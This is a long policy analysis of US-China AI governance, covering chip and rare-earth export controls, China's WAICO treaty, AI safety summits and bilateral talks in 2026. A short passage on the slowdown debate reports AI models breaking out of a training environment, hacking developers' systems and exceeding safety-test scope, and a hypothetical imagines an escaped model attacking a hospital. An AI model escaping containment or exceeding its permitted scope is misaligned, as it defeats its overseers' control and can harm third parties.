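The main defence of export controls is that sellers cannot restrict AI chips to peaceful uses. Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys 10,000 chips. A drug company could rent them in the morning to model proteins, and a military institute could use the same chips that afternoon to train software that finds missile launchers in satellite pictures. An inspector who visited in the morning would see only the protein modelling. Nuclear suppliers can ask for inspections that track uranium, but no comparable system exists for computing.

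Chips sold for civilian use can easily end up helping the Chinese army. DeepSeek, whose models the army is using in robot dogs, reported training its main 2024 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, one of the weaker chips designed for China after the first export controls. The police also buy from civilian technology companies. In 2019 the United States blacklisted SenseTime and other Chinese makers of face-recognition software over surveillance of the Uyghurs.

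Defenders of the controls add that no government has to arm a rival. No treaty obliges the United States to sell AI chips, and trade law allows exceptions for essential security interests, although China challenged the 2022 controls at the World Trade Organization that December.

This is enough to justify some controls, but American officials have sometimes stated a broader aim. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, Sullivan said that in certain technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goes beyond denying chips to weapons makers, and it is close to what China says the controls are for. The H200 payment also weakens the security argument, because collecting a quarter of the revenue doesn't reduce any danger in selling the chip to China.

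### China's own controls

China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and it has learned to use this. Its main recent measures, with their status in early December 2026, are:

| Date | Control | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, whatever the destination | In force |
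| October 2025 | Licences for five more, for related technology, and for some foreign goods with Chinese rare earths in them | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The April controls came two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a short blog brief from Global Rift, explains that the controls cover dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

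The October rules went much further. They were China's version of the American chip rules, and likewise covered exports by companies in other countries. A foreign manufacturer would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China would in principle have refused permission for sales to foreign armed forces, and would have reviewed case by case any sales for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

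China suspended the October rules for a year under a truce that Xi and Trump reached that month. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months while the two sides negotiated a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). In November China also extended its separate suspension of the ban on mineral exports to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

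Beijing has several ways to reconcile this with the right to technology. First, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes in the 2024 working paper that states have "the sovereignty to control dual use equipment, materials and technologies as necessary". Part V of the white paper makes the same argument. It presents China's export control law and its dual-use list, in force since December 2024, as contributions to non-proliferation, and a page later opposes export controls "as a tool for decoupling".

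China is consistent here, but it concedes most of the American position. Both governments now hold that a state may refuse to sell dual-use goods when its security requires it. They disagree about which refusals are "undue", and China's resolution provides no criteria for deciding this and names no body to decide it. The GSI's phrase about legitimate concerns has the same gap.

China's Commerce Ministry also argued in October 2025 that its controls were not bans, because it would approve applications for civilian use. On paper, that distinguishes the rare-earth licences from the American chip rules. The argument does not fit the 2024 minerals ban, which named the United States and made no general exception for civilian buyers.

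Chinese officials also describe some measures as retaliation for American ones. This is common in trade disputes, and the timing often supports them. The minerals ban, for example, came a day after a new American package of chip controls. But it is hard to present controls as non-proliferation when China suspends them as part of a trade truce, as it did with the October 2025 rules. The same is true of the American restrictions on the H20 chip, which Washington allowed to be exported again in return for magnets.

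In January 2026 China came closest to the American argument in its simplest form, which is that any government may refuse to arm a rival. After the Japanese prime minister suggested that an attack on Taiwan could justify Japanese military action, China banned dual-use exports to Japan's armed forces or for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military.

China's doctrine is harder to reconcile with the effect of its export controls on India, a developing country that no Chinese official had accused of starting the trade war. In 2025 Maruti Suzuki, a civilian buyer and India's largest carmaker, cut its near-term production plans for an electric car because China's controls kept it from getting enough rare-earth magnets.

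## China's proposals for an international AI body

In priority 15 of the concept paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised to promote "an international mechanism with broad participation" on AI. That promise led to a treaty creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai in July 2026, and nine more had signed by November. The ministry made the promise under the heading of security, but WAICO's announced work is mostly sharing technology and training people. Chinese officials have announced no safety duties for its members or for AI companies.

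### The 2023 initiative

Xi took the first step on 18 October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing. The US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before. Like the GSI, the initiative is a statement of policy that no state can join.

China's proposals apply the GSI's main ideas to AI. China holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, along with technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. It says that companies supplying AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they supply, and that nobody should use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs. China also supports discussions within the UN on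 setting up an international institution to govern AI.

By an equal right to develop AI, China seems to mean more than that no country may forbid another to try, since it lists supply restrictions among the obstacles. The narrower right would be easy to grant, but the broader one raises the same problem as China's UN resolutions on peaceful uses, which never specify which countries must sell, what they must sell, or to whom.

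In the initiative, China wants states to work together against terrorists, extremists and organised criminals who use AI. It asks developers to ensure that AI always stays under human control, to make their systems more predictable and easier to explain, and to build them so that others can review, monitor and trace them. It repeats the 2021 position paper's call for prudence in the military use of AI. It also proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk, without specifying who would run the tests.

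### From a proposal to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that he warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly". Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

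China also released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan on the day of Li's speech. Most of the points concern development: digital infrastructure, data, energy use, open-source software, AI in industry and public services, and help for poorer countries. One point covers safety and proposes risk assessment, tiered regulation, sharing information about threats, and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse.

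Xi promoted the organisation at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. The government was still preparing to set it up when it issued a white paper on global governance in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi opened that year's World AI Conference. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its seat in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the first signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.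 The Asian signatories included Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, Chinese officials put the total at 38. None of the countries named in these reports belongs to NATO, the European Union or the G7.

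### Its status at the end of 2026

Chinese officials call all 38 countries "founding members", but signing a treaty of this kind usually expresses only an intention to join. A state takes on obligations once it has ratified or accepted the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. China was the first to ratify, by a decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on 6 November. Sputnik reported that Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November and told its Foreign Ministry to notify China. Treaties normally enter into force after a set number of ratifications, which the official announcements do not give.

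In July Xi told the conference that the organisation had come into being, but in November officials were still trying to get it running. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning commission, said this work was under way, according to CRI's *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026) ("China promotes the practical operation of the world organisation for AI cooperation"). Six days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised to keep pushing for "substantive operation", Xinhua reported. So at the end of 2026 WAICO has a treaty, a host city and 38 signatories, but it has not begun its work.

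The agreement sets out WAICO's functions, structure, decision-making procedure and membership rules. Xinhua summarised these in July but did not explain how members will vote or who will pay. It described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and assured governments that joining would place no "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on their development of AI. Members remain free to work with anyone else.

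WAICO still offers more than the GSI, since a state can join it, ratify its treaty and presumably leave. But the obligations appear to concern membership, not how anyone builds or uses AI.

### Help with technology and duties of safety

WAICO has three announced priorities. The first is to build members' abilities through training, joint research and technical cooperation, so that developing countries gain access to AI. The second is to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to encourage open-source development. The third is to support the UN and carry out the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital policy that UN members adopted in 2024. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards.

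To support the first priority, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). In the GSI concept paper, China had promised the same number of places over the same period for security training. Officials at the conference also said China would provide powerful open-source models to the world, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

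Suppose Tanzania wants software to analyze chest X-rays in rural clinics. Through WAICO, its health ministry might send engineers to Shanghai for training, download a Chinese model and find a company to adapt it. This could do real good. But suppose the company then learns that the software often misses tuberculosis in children, or that users can get instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium from the underlying model. Nothing in WAICO's announced tasks would oblige the company to report the fault, or China to warn the other members.

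The table compares China's texts with the declaration from the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Military use | Main request to developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's initiative, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep AI under human control and traceable |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Test the most capable models for safety |
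| China's action plan, July 2025 | Yes | Not by name | No | Follow secure development practices |
| WAICO's announced priorities, July 2026 | No | No | No | None |

None of these texts binds AI developers. China's texts have become less specific about danger as its plans for an institution have become more concrete. The signatories did agree that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and the conference produced an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). That plan is a conference document and is not part of the treaty.

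Chinese officials recognize the dangers of AI, and China's domestic *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* includes the risk that AI escapes human control. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those rules cover political content as well as safety, but they show that Beijing is willing to bind AI developers at home while proposing only voluntary measures abroad.

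China's emphasis on open source is also hard to reconcile with its 2023 request for AI that others can monitor and trace. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The company cannot recall it or see who is using it. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) presents the Chinese model Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the world's largest open-source model. Publishing it helps countries that could never train such a model themselves, but the tension with monitoring and tracing grows as models become more capable.

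### Summits that others began

China's conduct at other governments' AI summits has varied. The table covers the general summits, which deal with civilian AI, plus one UN vote and the Paris Call of November 2026.

| Date | Text or decision | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Did not sign | Signed |
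| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Signed | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | UN vote to appoint a scientific panel | For | Against |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit over the objections of some British politicians. China joined 27 other countries and the European Union there in a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration covers loss of control as well as misuse in cyberattacks and biology. The next day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release.

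The organisers of the Seoul summit limited its leaders' session to ten countries and the EU, without China. (This was a different meeting from the military summit in Seoul that September.) China attended the ministers' session but did not sign the statement in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. A model might cross such a threshold by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading human oversight. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined the safety commitments that AI firms made at the same summit.

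The French organisers of the next summit shifted its focus to access, jobs and the environment. China signed its statement with about 60 other countries and organisations, while the United States and Britain refused. Chinese institutions also presented a new association on AI safety and development there, China's nearest equivalent to the British and American safety institutes. In New Delhi a year later, China, the United States and more than 80 other countries endorsed a voluntary declaration.

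China signed three broad declarations but stayed out when ministers in Seoul began to discuss specific thresholds. Its choices on military AI follow a similar pattern. Seoul is a single case, though, and the organisers had excluded China from the leaders' session the day before. That gives Beijing a fair complaint about exclusive groups and may have been reason enough not to sign.

### The UN and the calls of November 2026

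In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. The UN General Assembly adopted both by consensus.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to report on AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all governments. China had already supported both in its action plan. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can impose rules, and both exclude military AI, so China gave up little by supporting them.

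Two proposals in November 2026 went further. The first was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. China did not sign, but this is weak evidence of hostility to AI safety, since nearly every other country stayed out too and the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Even so, China's action plan had proposed sharing information about threats, which is close to one of the call's two main promises.

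UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the second proposal on 23 November. He asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China would find it much harder to object to this procedure than to a French one, because the forum would be the UN, every country could take part, and China promises "governance frameworks, standards and norms" in its concept paper. Independent oversight is the difficult part, since China asks for it on biological weapons but not on AI. China's condition of "extensive consensus" is also hard to meet in twelve months.

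### A forum for the excluded or a Chinese sphere of influence

China's best argument for WAICO is that Western governments have left most of the world out of their discussions on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. A commentary in *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, also complains that developing countries have been left out, and adds that AI governance is badly fragmented.

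Guterres gave the project some support. He attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The first signatories included Brazil and Indonesia, two large democracies with good relations with the West, so WAICO is not just a group of autocracies.

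However, excluded countries already have a seat in the UN's dialogue, and 155 of the UN's 193 members have not signed the WAICO agreement. Another organisation also adds to the fragmentation that *Economic Daily* deplores. In 2023 China wanted discussions inside the UN on a new institution, but it created WAICO through a separate treaty, with headquarters in Shanghai. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese business magazine *Caixin*, describes this as an attempt to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". Beijing can answer that WAICO promises to support the UN, and that the UN has little money for the practical help that poorer countries want.

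Critics argue that WAICO will spread Chinese technology and influence. Its second priority amounts to finding customers and partners for countries with technology to supply, and China is by far the largest supplier among the signatories. Members are also to promote "AI+", the name of China's own programme for putting AI into its economy. If they adopt Chinese technical standards as well, changing suppliers later may be expensive.

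Two features of the plan reduce this danger. A country that downloads an open model can run it on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch it off. Common standards, if open to all, can also make it easier to replace one supplier with another. The United States has an export programme for its own AI, and a government that can bargain with both powers is better off than one that depends on either.

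How much influence China gains from WAICO will depend on who controls its budget, staff and standards. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing a decade ago, is a useful comparison. China holds about a quarter of its votes, enough to block major decisions, but Britain, Germany and other Western countries joined early, and the bank adopted lending rules much like the World Bank's. WAICO does not yet have comparable members to push for rules that China might not choose.

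The criticism that WAICO is not binding also applies to nearly every other AI text in this comparison, including those by Western governments. Xinhua's assurance about constraints probably also helped to attract signatures, since few governments with young AI industries want those industries to face foreign rules. But China is the only signatory whose companies build models near the frontier. Safety duties for developers of such models would therefore fall almost entirely on Chinese firms, and China could propose them without asking much of the other 37 signatories.

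## Talks with the United States on AI risk

The World AI Cooperation Organization does not include the United States, whose companies build the most capable AI models, so China has to deal with Washington directly if it wants to limit the most severe AI risks. By December 2026 the two governments had set up a dialogue, agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and promised to keep humans in control. Neither had agreed to limit what its companies build or to let the other government check what they are building.

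### Geneva and the gap that followed

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI risk. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the US delegation, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led China's. The two governments issued no joint statement, and their separate accounts of the meeting were rather different.

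The Americans said they had explained their approach to making AI safe and had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The Chinese also wanted to discuss chips, which the Americans considered separate from the dangers they had come to discuss.

In August 2024 Chinese officials spoke of a second round of talks "at an appropriate time", but it never took place under Biden. Biden and Xi made their promise on nuclear weapons at their own meeting in Lima that November, not through these talks. Xi called AI a promising field for cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but no talks followed for almost a year.

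### The meetings of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. CSIS, in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, found that Trump and Xi discussed technology only lightly and that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned it. But they seem to have agreed on more than they announced, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that they discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments.

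Those talks took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, 28 months after the Geneva meeting. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as calling the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism".

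Bessent and He Lifeng also negotiate tariffs, so AI risk now has the attention of officials who can make deals. But either side can also withhold cooperation on AI risk to gain something in a trade dispute. China's own experts on AI risk work elsewhere, in the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. The seventh item creates a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

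ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese versions of the AI agreement. They are almost identical, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The White House said the two sides had agreed on that term, but China's version still uses "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while China promised it "in" November.

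Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers, China might regard this as a company's embarrassing accident and keep quiet, while the United States might regard it as an attack. A useful agreement would settle in advance whether such a case counts, who contacts the other government and how soon.

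In November, Bessent was still describing the channel as being set up. In a speech that Sputnik reported on 11 November, he said the United States had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China to protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings. Neither government appears to have published an account of a formal session that month.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

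The next day Bessent told an American broadcaster that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention any such agreement.

If Beijing confirms this, the promise would cover much more than the one in Lima, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also be less strict, since "involved" is weaker than "in control". It would not rule out autonomous weapons, and without a published text nobody can tell what counts as "major".

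| Meeting | What the United States sought | What China sought | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on safety; an end to Chinese misuse of AI | The UN as main channel; an end to restrictions | No joint text |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Joint responsibility for keeping AI under human control | A dialogue and a plan for the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military action; no global rules | Coordination on safety; human control of AI | A military promise, on Bessent's account |

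Both governments also brought complaints that the table leaves out. American officials accuse Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, which usually means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Asia Times expected this issue and the risks of advanced models to top the September agenda. China's main complaint was still about chips. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left that dispute unresolved.

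### The GSI's ideas in the talks

Neither China's list of September results nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions the GSI or a role for the UN in governing AI. But Chinese officials used several of the initiative's ideas.

Chinese officials presented AI first of all as a shared danger. At the White House, Xi said the two largest AI powers were responsible for keeping the technology under human control, Moneycontrol reported. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors in October that AI should "safeguard common security". "Common" is the first of the four adjectives in Xi's 2014 formula, and it implies that neither country can escape an AI disaster by being ahead in the technology.

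Equal security appears less directly. The first result on China's September list is a relationship "of strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In nuclear arms control, where the term comes from, strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first. Applied to AI, it would mean that neither country seeks a lead so large that the other has to fear it. China's long-standing objection to "absolute military advantage" makes the same point.

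The UN has been less prominent in these talks since Geneva. Wang proposed that China and the United States "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". This is sensible because any rule that both powers reject would achieve little. But it is somewhat at odds with the GSI's hostility to exclusive groups and with China's insistence that every country should help make the rules. Beijing could answer that the two powers would only prepare a proposal for the UN to consider. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes even a joint proposal unlikely for now.

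China still objects to technology restrictions and argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for them. But it no longer seems to insist on settling that dispute before cooperating on safety. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still asked for more cooperation on safety.

### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026, several heads of American AI companies called for slower development, and recent incidents gave them new reasons to do so. That July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* also cites break-ins by Anthropic's models, and cases in which Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi K3 exceeded the intended scope of safety tests. American and Chinese companies therefore both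 had models they could not fully contain.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay on the weekend of 12 September asking companies to pace their most advanced work so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Amodei wrote that pacing global development would "require cooperation with China". But he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping US limits on chip sales.

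Trump refused. On the Sunday he compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" and said he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. He promised "guardrails", and his administration reviews new models before release under a nominally voluntary scheme. But he has repeatedly said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and if he believes this, he has little reason to slow down.

In Beijing that same weekend, state security minister Chen Yixin published his list of six AI risks in an essay. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes it as a warning about threats to China's political, economic and social stability. Besides rumours and hacking, Chen wrote about war, arguing that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He cited AI-directed strikes in the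 American and Israeli war with Iran.

His essay suggests why Beijing can take AI risk seriously and still refuse to slow down. Some of the dangers that worry him come from other countries' use of AI, such as a foreign army finding targets faster or a foreign model finding flaws in Chinese software. Those dangers would grow if China stopped while others continued. A reader worried mainly about losing control of AI would draw the opposite conclusion, because a model that escapes its developers is dangerous regardless of which country built it.

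On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's proposal by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". State media went further and called the essay a Cold War playbook. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, who gave a better reason for rejecting the proposal. He said AI governance should not become a tool "to lock in existing technological advantages".

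### Why a pause can look like a trap

To illustrate Xin's objection, suppose two countries score their best models on a common scale. The leader has 100 points and gains 10 a year. The follower has 80 and gains 14 a year, because copying is easier than inventing. At these rates, the follower catches up in five years.

Suppose the leader proposes that both sides stop for three years. Its lead would otherwise have shrunk from 20 points to 8 in that time, but with the pause it stays at 20, even if nobody cheats. The leader can also restart faster, because it has spent the three years buying chips, which its export controls stop the follower from doing. To the follower, the proposal looks like a way to freeze the race at the moment that best suits the leader, whatever the leader's motives.

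Amodei's proposal is open to a stronger form of this complaint. Chen Qingrui reports that Amodei would have democracies slow down only as far as their companies can keep their lead over China. There is a serious argument for this, since a lead gives the leader time to work on safety without being overtaken, and chip controls give it more time. But American caution would then depend on holding back China's progress, and in the GSI's terms the United States would be making itself safer at China's expense.

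A verified mutual limit could answer the objection, depending on where the limit is set. If inspectors verified that the leader had stopped at 100 and the follower at 80, the leader would keep its advantage. If both instead agreed to stop at 110, the leader would reach the limit after one year and wait. The follower would reach it a little over a year later, and the two would then be level.

Verification is necessary because each government would otherwise suspect the other of continuing in secret. The leader would fear that the follower was cheating to overtake it, and the follower would fear that the leader had never stopped. The 1991 START treaty, a precedent from arms control, gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same ceiling on nuclear warheads and let each inspect the other's forces. The naval treaty of 1922 instead set unequal limits, allowing Japan three tons of battleship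 for every five that Britain and the United States each had, and Japan came to resent the ratio and left the treaty.

An equal limit on Chinese and American AI capabilities would be very hard to negotiate. There is no agreed scale for measuring those capabilities. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its demand for power, but with better training methods, a smaller one can train an equally capable model. Inspectors would also need access to companies and perhaps military laboratories, where both governments keep secrets.

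As the leader, the United States would also give up more under an equal ceiling, because China could catch up. Amodei regards China as an autocracy whose lead in AI would endanger American security, so in his view the ceiling would reduce one danger but create another. Trump's refusal to give up the lead is enough to rule out an equal ceiling.

China has not proposed a limit that treats both countries alike either. Xin's objection is fair against a freeze or a slowdown that preserves the existing lead, but it does not apply to an equal limit. Beijing could test American intentions by proposing one, with inspectors to verify it. It has asked for inspectors in biology but not for AI, which suggests that it may value the freedom to develop AI as much as Washington does.

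### Unofficial dialogues

Scholars and former officials have kept talking during most of the gaps between official meetings. The longest-running series on AI and national security began in 2019. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, convenes it with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. In *From Geneva*, a 2026 Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the talks for seven years, discusses concerns both sides share about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks.

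Scientists hold their own talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on several red lines. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and none should help design weapons of mass destruction. Governments have not adopted these red lines, which concern what AI systems do, regardless of which country builds them.

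Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, two participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua series, published more specific proposals in September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving the targeted government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. The system might instead have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been hijacked by someone else.

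Their measures would work at different points in such a crisis:

- Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.
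- Jiang wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words for very different amounts of machine autonomy.
- He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated attacks and responses could escalate faster than people can intervene.

A shared definition of human control may be the most useful of these. China and the United States both already promise human control, but Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement shows that agreeing on a phrase can settle little. A definition might say, for example, that an officer must see the evidence for a strike and have a minimum time to reject the strike. It would also expose differences that both governments can now avoid discussing.

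Suppose an American defensive program traces an intrusion to a server in China and automatically disables the server. The server also carries traffic for a Chinese missile unit, whose commanders suddenly lose contact with a base. An American officer calls on the hotline to explain that the program acted without orders and has been shut down. The call gives China's commanders a reason to wait, but not proof, because a real attacker might say the same thing. Above all, they would want the interference to stop, but they would also want evidence they could check quickly, such as the program's logs.

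Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a Chinese official would answer a call on an emergency hotline. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after the United States found a Chinese balloon over its territory. The GSI concept paper, which praises dialogue, came out the same month. Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A hotline for emergencies that unfold in minutes would need duty officers with permission to speak before the leaders have decided.

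Neither government has endorsed the proposals. The incident channel agreed on in September resembles Jiang's hotline, but Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the summit, and there is no evidence that the experts supplied the idea. The official plan also does not specify whether the armed forces will run the channel, which was central to Jiang's proposal.

### A reason to cooperate or a list of conditions

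Analysts disagree about whether Beijing's security ideas help or hinder agreement on AI. Few mention the GSI by name when discussing these talks, but their disagreement bears directly on it. If security is indivisible, China has a reason to warn Washington about an escaped model even during a trade dispute. But Beijing can also use the same doctrine to argue that the United States must first respect China's concerns about chips, Taiwan or anything else.

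More hopeful analysts can point to a growing list of agreements. Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons an important point of convergence, but adds that both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear systems. Fudan University (2026) judged after the May summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". At the Xiangshan Forum in September, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

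China has also cooperated when its conditions were not met. It agreed to the September dialogue while American chip controls were in force, and its Foreign Ministry afterwards called the talks an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting went ahead soon after the new chip rule, which Beijing could have used as a reason to cancel. This is even stronger evidence that an end to restrictions is not a firm precondition.

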